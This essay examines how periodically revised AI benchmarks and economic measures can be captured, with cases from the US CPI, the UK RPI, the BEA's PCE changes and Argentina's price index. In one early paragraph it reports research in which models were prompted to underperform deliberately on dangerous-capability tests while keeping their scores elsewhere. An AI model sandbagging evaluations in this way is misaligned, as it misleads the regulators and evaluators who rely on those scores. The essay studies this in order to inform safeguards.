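# Keeping periodically revised AI benchmarks and standards safe from capture

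## Why measures are revised and how a revision can be captured

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers, companies and governments use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks consist of a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers, and a system's score is the share it gets right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that supported a levelling rod and gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. In finance, a benchmark is a published reference rate, such as the interest rates that loan contracts refer to.

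An evaluation standard is a written rule for testing, reporting on or auditing AI systems. The European technical standards that support the EU's AI Act are examples, as would be the rules of the frontier AI standards body now planned in the United States.

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre point out that the AI Act relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Companies also use high scores to attract customers and investors. Sometimes a developer would prefer a low score, for instance on a test of dangerous capabilities that might lead to regulation of its model. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that low scores can be produced deliberately. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while maintaining their performance on harmless ones.

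### How AI benchmarks wear out

A benchmark reaches saturation when the leading systems all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They took the best five models on a test, with s₁ as the top score and s₅ as the fifth, and divided the gap between them by the noise to expect in it:

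R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

Here n is the number of test questions. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the top model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. Then SE is about 0.079, R is about 0.25 and the index is about 0.94, which counts as very high. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, the threshold for high saturation.

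That count is fairly uncertain because it depends on how the noise is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, while Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. Dividing by n lowers the index in the example from 0.94 to 0.13, which counts as low. In their own sensitivity check, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, which I think is too few to conclude much from.

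Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. Developers train models on text from the web, where most benchmarks are posted, so contamination can happen by accident. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. The model regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones.

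A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing any of the questions, by training on tasks in the same style. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. Once people know which number they are judged by, they work to improve that number, and it stops tracking what it was meant to measure. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), call this the measurement trap and argue that AI makes it worse. A school can teach to the test only if its teachers understand the test and change their lessons, but an AI model can adapt to an evaluation without anyone planning it, because the benchmark becomes part of what training rewards. The argument is strongest where the benchmark, or something very like it, is part of training, and Gasser and colleagues do not estimate how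 often that happens.

A benchmark can become saturated quickly. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

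### Revision and its risks

A measure stops working if nobody revises it, but anyone who can revise it can also bias it. The reviser, meaning the person or body that decides on a revision, chooses the tasks, the scoring and the date. Each choice can help some of the parties measured and hurt others. Leaving an old test unchanged is also a choice, and it favors whoever leads on that test.

Gasser and colleagues want revision to become routine. They propose sunset clauses, under which a benchmark lapses unless someone revalidates it, and several evaluators with different incentives to guard against capture. Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to write down at the design stage how they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. Much of the field's attention has gone to documentation instead. The quality checklist in Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), for example,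 has nineteen criteria for documentation and three for maintenance. Sunset clauses would force the field to maintain the benchmarks it wants to keep, but someone would still have to revalidate them, and frequent revision gives interested parties more chances to interfere.

A revision deliberately changes what a measure contains or how it is calculated. Correcting an error is different, because it fixes something that was wrong by the measure's own rules. The third version of ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests, is a clear example of a revision. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third requires AI agents to adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments.

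The FrontierMath revision is closer to a pure correction. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all its tiers. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, and links to the old version. Fixing a wrong answer doesn't change what the benchmark measures, but removing problems changes the mix, which can by itself change a model's score. Outsiders can use a public changelog to tell which kind of change was made, whereas without one a reviser could present a substantive change as a correction.

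A revision should preserve continuity, meaning that people can still compare results from before and after it. This is in tension with the reason for revising, because the more a revision changes, the harder that comparison becomes. A revision also needs legitimacy, meaning that those bound by it accept it because they accept how the reviser made it. Acceptance matters most from those the revision makes worse off, such as a lab that drops from first place to fourth.

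### What counts as capture

Capture is the steady shift of a measure or rule away from its public purpose and towards the interests of a government or the parties measured. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

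One of Stigler's examples is a technical limit that looks like a matter for engineers. By the early 1930s every American state restricted the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where the average rail haul was longer and trucks were therefore less of a threat to the railroads. Limits were also looser in states with more farm trucks and in states with better roads. Texas and Louisiana capped payloads at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations and at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, a difference that road wear does not seem to explain.

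Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, accept that capture is real but think scholars diagnose it far too easily. Stigler held that one should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. Almost every rule leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Under their definition, capture requires "the intent and action of the industry itself", and a claim of capture has to establish three things:

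- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be mistaken;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards a special interest;
- action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither benefit nor motive alone meets this bar. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted it. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss real cases. That risk is reasonable when accusing someone, but a body designing safeguards, the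 rules and arrangements meant to make capture harder, does not need to wait for proof of intent.

The first requirement is hard to apply to AI benchmarks. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests reading the public interest from statutes, which works for an evaluation standard backed by law. For a private benchmark, the only source is its makers' account of what it measures, and Eriksson and colleagues report that many benchmarks lack a clear one. When nobody has written down a test's purpose, it is very difficult to show that someone has moved the test away from it.

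Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing it. Capture can tighten rules to keep competitors out, as Stigler feared, or loosen them, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. An established AI company might gain from an evaluation standard that only the largest firms can afford to meet, or from one so lax that everybody passes.

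Their book concentrates on industry, but they accept that other interests can also capture a rule. In industry capture, the parties being measured distort the measure. In political capture, a government distorts it, for instance because it wants a lower inflation figure. A government can often replace officials or change the law, while companies more often have money, information and staff that the reviser needs.

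Plenty of bad measurement involves no capture. Gasser and colleagues cite the Hubble Space Telescope, which was launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instruments that checked it were miscalibrated. The error was consistent, but it benefited nobody.

Honest disagreement and legitimate influence are harder to tell from capture, because the people arguing often do have something to gain. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the official test set-up for ARC-AGI-3. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the company's model did much better when it could retain its earlier reasoning and compact a long history. The set-up mattered again in December, when *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a score of 100% for a later OpenAI model, but only with a special arrangement. People can fairly disagree about whether a test should allow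 such help, because that depends on what the test is for. OpenAI had an obvious stake, but it argued in public and named the settings, so anyone could reply. A company that won the same change in private, from a reviser dependent on its money, would deserve much more suspicion.

### How a revision can be captured

The most direct way to capture a revision is to choose the revisers. Whoever appoints them can pick people who already share their views, and never has to give them instructions. The prospect of a later job in the industry can also influence revisers without any instruction. Funding is nearly as direct, since a funder can attach conditions or decline to pay for the next version.

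Dependence on industry expertise is a subtler route to capture. People who understand the most capable AI systems tend to work for the companies that build them. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to research cited by Eriksson and colleagues. A reviser who relies on those companies for advice may come to share their assumptions without noticing. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as cultural capture and hold it to the same standard of evidence, which requires showing that the firms set out to achieve it.

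Access to the test questions matters more for AI than for most other measures. A developer that sees the questions early can train on them, or can learn which proposed changes would hurt its model and lobby against them. Unequal access biases comparisons between models even when the reviser has no conflict of interest. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

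The timing of a revision can also favor one company. A company that hears of the revision before its competitors gets months to prepare, and a delay lets the leader on the old version keep advertising its lead.

Finally, the parties being measured can threaten to stop recognizing the measure. A benchmark has little influence if the main developers stop reporting results on it, and they have many alternatives. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers. Carpenter and Moss describe a comparable option for banks, which arranged their business to fall under the least rigorous regulator. A government can make the same threat by refusing to accept a standard in its own rules.

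### Four questions for every case

These routes suggest what to ask about any measure that people revise, whether it tracks prices, profits or the abilities of an AI system.

1. Who decides on a revision? This covers who appoints the revisers, how long they serve and whose advice they depend on.
2. Who pays? A funder with a stake in the result matters most when it can stop paying after an unwelcome decision.
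3. Who can override the decision? A court or legislature that can reverse a captured reviser can also put pressure on an honest one.
4. How does the reviser join old and new results? The usual method is linking, which means running both versions over the same period or on the same subjects. If nobody does this, outsiders cannot tell how much of a change in the numbers came from the world and how much from the revision.

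## How consumer price indexes are revised

A consumer price index measures how the prices that households pay change over time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency within the Department of Labor, publishes the main American index, the Consumer Price Index (CPI), every month. The BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2020), part of its handbook of methods, describes the CPI as tracking "a representative basket of consumer goods and services".

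A lot of money depends on how BLS does this. Congress tied Social Security pensions to the CPI in 1973 and many parts of the tax code in 1981, according to the slides in *Overview of the Consumer Price* (2014). A higher reading raises pensions and lowers income tax, because the tax brackets move up faster. The government that pays for the index therefore has a direct stake in the result.

### The basket and its weights

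BLS builds the index in two stages. It first combines the prices of similar items into a basic index, such as one for apples in Chicago. It then averages the basic indexes, giving each a weight equal to its share of household spending. In its simplest form the calculation is:

I = 100 × Σ wᵢ × (pᵢ now / pᵢ at the start)

Here wᵢ is the spending share of category i and pᵢ is its price. If gasoline makes up 3% of spending and its price rises 10%, the index rises 0.3%.

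The weights come from household surveys and go out of date as people change what they buy. During the pandemic, gasoline fell from 3.37% of spending in 2019 to 2.57% in 2020. The weights also depend on whose spending the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts. According to the BLS paper *Weight (wait) up! Increasing the Relevance of Consumer Price Index Weights* (2023), gasoline made up 4.0% of wage earners' spending in 2019 and 2020 but 2.2% of elderly people's. Social Security increases follow the wage earners' index, so they reflect wage earners' spending rather than retirees'.

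For the first 50 years of the CPI, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) updated the weights only every 10 to 15 years. It moved to two-year updates in 2002 and yearly updates in January 2023. The BLS's *2023 CPI Weight Information* explains that yearly updates cut the average age of the spending data from 36 months to 24. BLS tested the change on past data and found it would have lowered measured inflation by 0.031 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2020.

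That effect is small, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) still gave users plenty of warning. Its researchers had recommended looking into yearly updates in 2009. BLS did the detailed research in 2021, announced the decision in May 2022 and published a formal notice, *Updating Spending Weights Annually* (2022), in August. The first index with the new weights came out in February 2023, nine months after the announcement.

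### Linking the old basket to the new one

A new basket costs a different amount from the old one, and that difference isn't inflation. BLS keeps it out of the index by pricing both baskets in the same month and joining them there. Suppose the index stands at 110 in the overlap month, using the old basket. The new basket costs $550 that month, and BLS sets this equal to 110. A month later the new basket costs $561, which is 2% more, so the index reads 112.2:

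110 × (561 / 550) = 112.2

Only the change from $550 to $561 affects the index, so swapping baskets cannot cause a jump in the month of the swap.

After the 2023 update, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published what the index would have been if it had kept the old weights:

| | December 2022 | January 2023, new weights | January 2023, old weights | June 2023, new weights | June 2023, old weights |
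|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 296.80 | 299.17 | 299.15 | 305.11 | 305.16 |
| Piped gas | 267.68 | 285.41 | 288.30 | 219.27 | 218.81 |

The overall index was slightly higher in January and slightly lower by June with the new weights than with the old ones. The difference was larger in some categories, such as piped gas, which rose 6.6% in January with the new weights and 7.7% with the old ones. Anyone who suspected BLS of picking weights to lower inflation could check this table and see that the overall effect was tiny.

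Linking carries old errors forward. BLS doesn't recalculate the official CPI when it improves a method, because the old figures have already been used to adjust pensions and contracts. Inflation figures from 1980 and 2020 were therefore calculated with different methods. For long comparisons, economists can use a separate BLS research series that recalculates inflation since 1978 with current methods.

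Frequent linking can also introduce an error called chain drift. For example, suppose an economy has two goods that each take half of spending. One goes on sale at half price, so the index falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 of its starting level. Shoppers stock up, and the discounted good now takes 80% of spending. Statisticians update the weights, then the sale ends and the price doubles back to normal. This multiplies the index by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The index is now at 0.75 × 1.8 = 1.35, which shows 35% inflation even though both prices are back where they started.

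Real price indexes usually drift much less than this. But the risk of drift was one reason BLS chose two-year updates over yearly ones in the 1990s. It checked for drift again in 2021 and found none before switching to yearly updates.

### Substitution bias and the Boskin Commission

A fixed basket doesn't reflect how people buy less of what has become expensive. Suppose a family buys 10 pounds each of two kinds of apple, both at $2 a pound, and one kind goes up to $3. The same basket now costs $50 instead of $40, a rise of 25%. The family can eat about as well for less than $50 by buying more of the cheaper kind, so 25% overstates the rise in its cost of living. Economists call this error substitution bias.

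It can occur at either stage of the calculation, within a category, as with the apples, or between categories, as when people switch from beef to chicken. New products cause a separate problem. Cell phones entered the CPI only in 1998, after years of falling prices that were left out of the index. Changes in quality are even harder to adjust for, because a car that costs 5% more but lasts longer hasn't really gone up by 5%.

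In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists to estimate the CPI's total error. Their chairman was Michael Boskin of Stanford University, who had been President George H. W. Bush's chief economic adviser. Their final report, in December 1996, concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed 0.4 points to substitution, 0.1 to shoppers moving to cheaper stores and 0.6 to new products and better quality.

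After ten years, an error of 1.1 points a year would make a pension linked to the index about 12% higher than the cost of living justified. The commission calculated that the bias would add $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006 and $691 billion to the national debt by that year.

Critics saw the exercise as a way to cut pensions and raise taxes without a vote on either, and they had some grounds for suspicion. The deficit dominated politics in Washington, and the economist Dean Baker pointed out that all five members had already said the index ran too high. In January 1995 Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, had threatened to take away the bureau's funding and give its job to another agency if it didn't fix the index within about 30 days.

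The commission was probably still right that the index overstated inflation. Its substitution estimates drew on measurements by BLS's own researchers. The estimate for quality and new products made up more than half of the total and relied much more on judgment, so the 1.1-point figure was imprecise. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd of the Federal Reserve reexamined the bias in 2003, after BLS had made several improvements, and still found that it was upward, at about 0.9 points. A revision can be correct even if its sponsors are politically motivated, so Carpenter and Moss require proof of more than motive before they call something capture.

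Under Commissioner Katharine Abraham, BLS made the changes that it could turn into a repeatable procedure, but would not just subtract a number from the index. In 1999 it switched most basic indexes to a geometric mean, which multiplies price ratios together and takes a root. For the two kinds of apple, this gives √(1.5 × 1) = 1.225, a rise of 22.5% instead of 25%. The formula is exactly right if shoppers keep spending the same amount on each kind. BLS also extended its statistical adjustments for quality and, in 2002, began updating the weights every two years.

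To account for consumers switching between categories, BLS created a new index, the Chained CPI, and left the old one in place. The BLS economist Patrick Jackman describes the new index, which first appeared in August 2002. Its formula uses spending data from both of the periods being compared, so it reflects this switching. But spending data take time to arrive, so BLS has to publish a preliminary figure and revise it later. That makes the index awkward to use for pensions, which the government would have to pay based on the preliminary figure.

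Because BLS published both indexes, elected politicians could decide which one to use for taxes and benefits. Congress moved the income tax brackets to the Chained CPI in its 2017 tax law, which gradually raises taxes. It has left Social Security on the older index, even though President Obama proposed switching it in 2013. Pensioners and taxpayers could see who had made each choice and vote accordingly. If BLS had quietly replaced the formula for everyone, its statisticians would have made the decision without a vote.

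### The UK Retail Prices Index

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) shows what can happen when the law protects continuity too strongly. For part of its basket, including clothing, the RPI uses the Carli formula, which divides each item's new price by its old price and takes the ordinary average of the results.

Suppose one shop raises the price of a shirt from £10 to £20 while another cuts its price from £20 to £10. The price ratios are 2 and 0.5, which the Carli formula averages to 1.25, a rise of 25%. The next year both shops return to their original prices, and the formula gives 1.25 again. Linking the two years gives 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, so the index has risen by about 56% even though the shirts cost the same as they did at the start. A geometric mean would have shown no change in either year.

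The problem got worse in 2010, when the Office for National Statistics changed how it collected clothing prices and the measured prices became more variable. The law made the problem difficult to fix. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 requires the UK Statistics Authority to publish the RPI every month. Before changing the index's coverage or basic calculation, the authority must ask the Bank of England whether the change is fundamental and would materially harm holders of certain government bonds. If the Bank thinks so, the authority also needs the consent of the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister.

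These bonds pay interest in line with the RPI, so their holders gain when it is too high. The bonds' terms also let holders demand early repayment if a change to the index badly hurt them. Pension funds own many of these bonds because they have promised RPI-linked pensions. Bondholders had been promised payments tied to a particular index, so it was reasonable for them to want it kept stable, but they also had a strong interest in keeping a formula that overstated inflation.

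In 2012 the National Statistician, Jil Matheson, consulted on replacing the Carli formula, and most people who replied wanted no change. In January 2013 she concluded that the formula fell short of international standards, but recommended keeping it because users valued a continuous series for long-term contracts. In March the statistics authority withdrew the RPI's status as a National Statistic, the official mark of quality, although the law still required the index to be published.

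The Office for National Statistics tried the American solution of publishing a corrected index, called RPIJ, alongside the original, but dropped it in 2017 after few people had adopted it. A second index helps people writing new contracts, but it doesn't change contracts that already name the old one. In the United States, Congress could switch the tax brackets to the new index with one law because it controlled the rule that referred to the index, but nobody had that power over thousands of private British pension schemes.

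Meanwhile the error moved money from some people to others. The government tied student loan interest and limits on rail fares to the RPI, but from 2011 it raised most benefits and public pensions in line with a lower index. In 2019 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee called this "index shopping". The committee put the gain to bondholders from the 2010 clothing change at around £1 billion a year and criticized the authority for refusing to correct an error it acknowledged.

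The authority then asked to bring the RPI into line with CPIH, a broader index that includes the costs of owning a home. The Chancellor refused to allow the change before 2030, when the last of the specially protected bonds matures and the consent rule no longer applies. It is due in February 2030 and will probably lower RPI inflation by somewhat less than a percentage point a year. Investors estimated their losses at around £100 billion, and the government has offered no compensation. Trustees of the BT, Ford and Marks & Spencer pension schemes challenged the decision in court and lost in 2022.

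The bondholders' protection was written openly into law, unlike in the usual picture of capture, but the result was similar. Correcting the formula will have taken 17 years from when the National Statistician found it below standard, and throughout that time a legal barrier protected those who gained from the error. Giving the Chancellor the final say was also strange, because the Treasury stands to both gain and lose money from a change to the formula. It pays interest on RPI-linked bonds and collects interest on RPI-linked student loans.

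One advantage of the long delay was that anyone who has bought an RPI-linked bond since November 2020 has known the change would come in 2030. A much shorter notice period might have achieved most of that at a lower cost to students and rail passengers.

### The firing of the BLS commissioner

In the United States, by contrast, the danger is that the law does little to restrain a president who dislikes the numbers. On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the BLS commissioner, hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report. He called the figures "rigged". The dispute was about employment figures, but the BLS commissioner is also responsible for the consumer price index.

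McEntarfer's fixed term protected her only as long as presidents chose to respect it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* notes that 86 senators, including JD Vance, had voted to confirm her, and that her four-year term had begun in January 2024. But the statute sets the term at four years "unless sooner removed" and doesn't limit the reasons for removal. The Supreme Court has since ruled on presidential removal power more generally, which matters for any new body Congress might want to shield.

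No one has produced evidence that BLS manipulated the figures before or after the firing. In Argentina, by contrast, the government interfered with the price index itself. The firing could still do harm by making people doubt the numbers. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (April 2026), Bloom, Groshen and colleagues tried to estimate the economic cost of that doubt. Erica Groshen ran BLS from 2013 to 2017.

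They started from the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index, which counts newspaper articles that mention uncertainty about economic policy. It averaged 251.2 in the week before the firing and 378.0 in the week that began with it, a rise of 126.8 points. They then worked out the cost as follows:

1. The jobs report also contained unusually large revisions to earlier months, which can raise uncertainty on their own. Using the pattern from earlier jobs reports since 1985, they reduced the rise to 118.4 points.
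2. Of 253 news articles that mentioned "uncertainty" that week, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS. They therefore attributed 18.6% of the rise to the firing, or 22 points.
3. Earlier research had associated a month-long rise of 90 points with a 1.1% fall in industrial production. Scaled down to 22 points for one week, this is a fall of about 0.06%.
4. Applied to the whole American economy, 0.06% comes to $19.3 billion. The bureau's yearly budget was $704 million, so they concluded that trust in its statistics is worth about $25 for every $1 of budget.

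This figure is extremely uncertain. The second step matters most, and Bloom and colleagues also tried another version of it. Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, had announced her resignation on the same day, so they compared the number of articles about McEntarfer with the number about Kugler. By this measure, the firing accounted for 70% of the rise and the cost was $73 billion, nearly four times the first estimate. Trump had also announced new tariffs on dozens of countries on the evening of July 31. The 18.6% figure is meant to exclude the effects of events like this, but counting search results is a crude way to do so.

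The uncertainty index also measures news coverage, so a story that newspapers cover heavily will raise it even if no company changes its plans. Nobody observed the lost output, and the third step applies a relationship for industrial production to the whole economy, which is mostly services and less volatile.

Bloom and colleagues think their estimate is conservative, because the public lost only a little of its trust and the statistics have many other uses. They note, for example, that an error of 0.1 percentage points in the CPI could cost pensioners or the Treasury about $1 billion. They may be right, but the ratio compares the harm from one shock to trust with the cost of running the whole agency, so it doesn't mean that an extra dollar for BLS would bring in $25. The study supports the weaker claim that an attack on a statistical agency can plausibly cost far more than the agency does.

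### A new commissioner and a smaller agency

The Senate was a better safeguard than the fixed term. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined BLS in 2015. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on August 7, 2026 by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Reuters). The vote was much closer than McEntarfer's, but the Senate voted on dozens of nominees together, so the margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of Matsumoto.

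The career staff also kept publishing unwelcome numbers. BLS reported job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026, and a jump in inflation during the war with Iran. A few hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, the agency published the largest downward revisions to job growth since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

At his confirmation hearing, Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that BLS would announce it in advance with supporting research. This is a good rule, and the 2023 change in weights followed much the same steps. But it is one commissioner's promise, and the president can fire him. It also depends on career staff being able to safely reject a change. The administration wants to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, and Groshen told Mutikani she feared this would include people at the statistical agencies.

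There are also fewer of those staff. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* reports that the administration cut more than 264,000 federal positions in its first 18 months, with large cuts at statistical and research agencies. More than a third of senior positions at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, by an estimate Mutikani cites. The administration had also disbanded the outside advisory boards that reviewed the methods of BLS and the Commerce Department.

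Some of the damage to the data is already visible. In 2025 BLS reduced the sample of prices it collects for the CPI and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes, which track what businesses receive for their products. A 43-day government shutdown then prevented it from publishing monthly inflation rates for October and November. BLS had been short of money for years under both parties, so one administration isn't responsible for all of this. A budget cut makes the figures noisier without pushing measured inflation up or down, and it leaves fewer experienced people to notice or resist a bad revision.

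### The 2026 change to the Federal Reserve's preferred index

In mid-2026 a dispute broke out over a decision by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, to change the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index in ways that would lower measured inflation. *Methodology Changes Could Make Inflation Look Better, Raising Public Skepticism* (Walker, 2026) wrongly reported that the Federal Reserve was adjusting how it measures inflation. The Federal Reserve uses the PCE index for its 2% inflation target, but the BEA made the decision. The changes did not affect the CPI or the pensions and tax brackets linked to it.

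The dispute had started a few months earlier. BEA uses many CPI components to build the PCE index, including one for legal services. BLS mostly stopped publishing that component in 2023 because the data were poor, but kept supplying the figures to BEA. In January 2026 the component jumped. Employ America (2026), a think tank that forecasts the PCE index, found that BEA had replaced the component with producer price data for that month alone without telling the public. Users learned the reason from private communications that later leaked through other outlets.

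Employ America accepted that the legal services data were bad and said it did not suspect ill intent. It objected that other components are just as unreliable, but BEA had intervened only when one came out surprisingly high. An agency that throws out bad data when they raise inflation, but keeps them when they lower it, will bias the index even if each decision is defensible.

BEA handled the permanent change better. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), which appeared on June 24, announced three changes that would take effect on September 30:

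- For legal services, BEA would use producer prices permanently, starting with the data for 2024.
- For investment advice, it would estimate the quantity of services from employment in the industry.
- For computer software, it would add producer prices for games and online services to the existing CPI component.

The case for the second change is especially good. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) explains that many advisers charge a fixed percentage of a client's portfolio. If the fee was 1% and the portfolio grew by 20%, the old method counted this as a 20% rise in the price of advice, so a booming stock market raised measured inflation.

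Analysts expected the three changes to take about 0.2 percentage points off core PCE inflation, which excludes food and energy and stood at 3.4% in May. President Trump was demanding lower interest rates at the time, and lower inflation figures make those easier to justify. Stephen Miran, whom Trump had appointed to the Federal Reserve's board, was a prominent advocate of the changes and had pushed for faster rate cuts while on the board. He had criticized the treatment of investment fees in a December 2025 speech and published a paper on software prices with two Fed economists in May 2026.

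An interested party argued for the changes, and they went in the direction he wanted, but this is well short of capture. Axios called the changes "entirely defensible on technical grounds", and there is no evidence that anyone ordered BEA to make them. When the stock market falls, the new method for investment advice will give higher inflation than the old one would have.

The process was the weaker point. BEA gave about 14 weeks' notice, while BLS had given nine months for a change about one-sixth as large. BEA also announced the changes as decisions, not proposals. Neither its June notice nor its August follow-up (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) included an estimate of the effect on inflation, so the public got that number from banks and journalists. Vikas Patel of Employ America asked BEA to be more open about timing, weights and past revisions, and to examine other categories with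 the same problems.

BEA also differs from BLS in how it keeps results comparable. It recalculates past figures, in this case back to early 2021, so that the recent figures all follow the new method. This avoids a break in the series and suits an index used to guide interest rates, but it would cause serious disruption for one used to set pensions. The yearly update also brings in new survey and tax data, so when an old figure changes, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change comes from the new methods and how much from better data.

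That became a practical problem on September 30. PCE inflation for August came in at 3.4%, below the 3.7% forecasters had expected, and core inflation was 3.0%, according to 김 (2026), in *[속보] 美 8월 PCE 물가 전년비 3.4%↑…예상치 밑돌아*. The monthly rise matched the forecast, which suggests much of the surprise came from revisions to earlier months. Campbell (2026), in *August PCE inflation comes in lower, but with a twist*, reported that the new methods made it unclear how much weight to put on the lower figure. A table of August inflation under the old and new methods, like the one BLS published in 2023, would have largely settled the question.

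## Two captured measures, Argentina's price index and LIBOR

Starting in 2007, Argentina's government altered its official price index for years to report lower inflation. Over much the same period, several large banks profited from distorting LIBOR, an interest rate calculated from their own estimates. The first is political capture and the second is industry capture. Both distortions continued for years after outsiders noticed them.

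### The takeover of Argentina's statistics office

The National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC) publishes Argentina's consumer price index. In 2006 annual inflation passed 12%, and price controls were failing to contain it. Guillermo Moreno, the official in charge of those controls, wanted to know which shops INDEC collected its prices from. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, refused to tell him because the law required the names to be kept secret. A government that knows which shops are sampled can lower the index by holding down prices only in those shops. A chart in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) places these attempts to identify the shops shortly before the government took over INDEC.

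In January 2007 the government took direct control of INDEC and removed Bevacqua and others who calculated the index. This required only new staff, not a new law or formula. INDEC changed its method in 2008, when it introduced an index with 440 items instead of 818.

The government had an obvious financial motive, because much of its debt was linked to the index. If a bond's principal of 100 pesos is tied to the index, the government owes 120 pesos after a year in which it reports 20% inflation, but only 108 if it reports 8%. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, mentions a second possible motive. A low inflation forecast in the budget let the government avoid sharing extra tax income with the provinces. But he doubts that either motive explains much, since the savings were negligible next to the economic harm. He thinks the government more likely wanted to hide what it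 believed was a temporary rise in prices, and then found the lie increasingly hard to admit.

Few people believed the new figures. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% in 2007, while surveys of expected inflation reached 30% by the end of the year. Private economists and provincial governments published higher estimates. The government answered that their samples were small and unrepresentative, which was a reasonable criticism of some of the estimates. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing.

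Most of them stopped. Opposition members of Congress then began releasing an average of the private estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them from the fines. Seven provinces, which depended on federal money, announced that they would no longer publish their own figures.

### Checking the index against online prices

Alberto Cavallo, an economist then at MIT, measured Argentine prices in a way the government couldn't block. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on the website of the country's largest supermarket each day. It did the same in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. On average, each retailer sold about 20,000 products.

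For each type of product, Cavallo took the geometric mean of the daily price changes. He then combined the types using the official weights, except in Venezuela, where he couldn't sort the products into official categories. He compared the result with the official figures for the same kinds of goods (food, drinks and household products), which made up 49% of Argentina's index. The comparison left out rents and most services.

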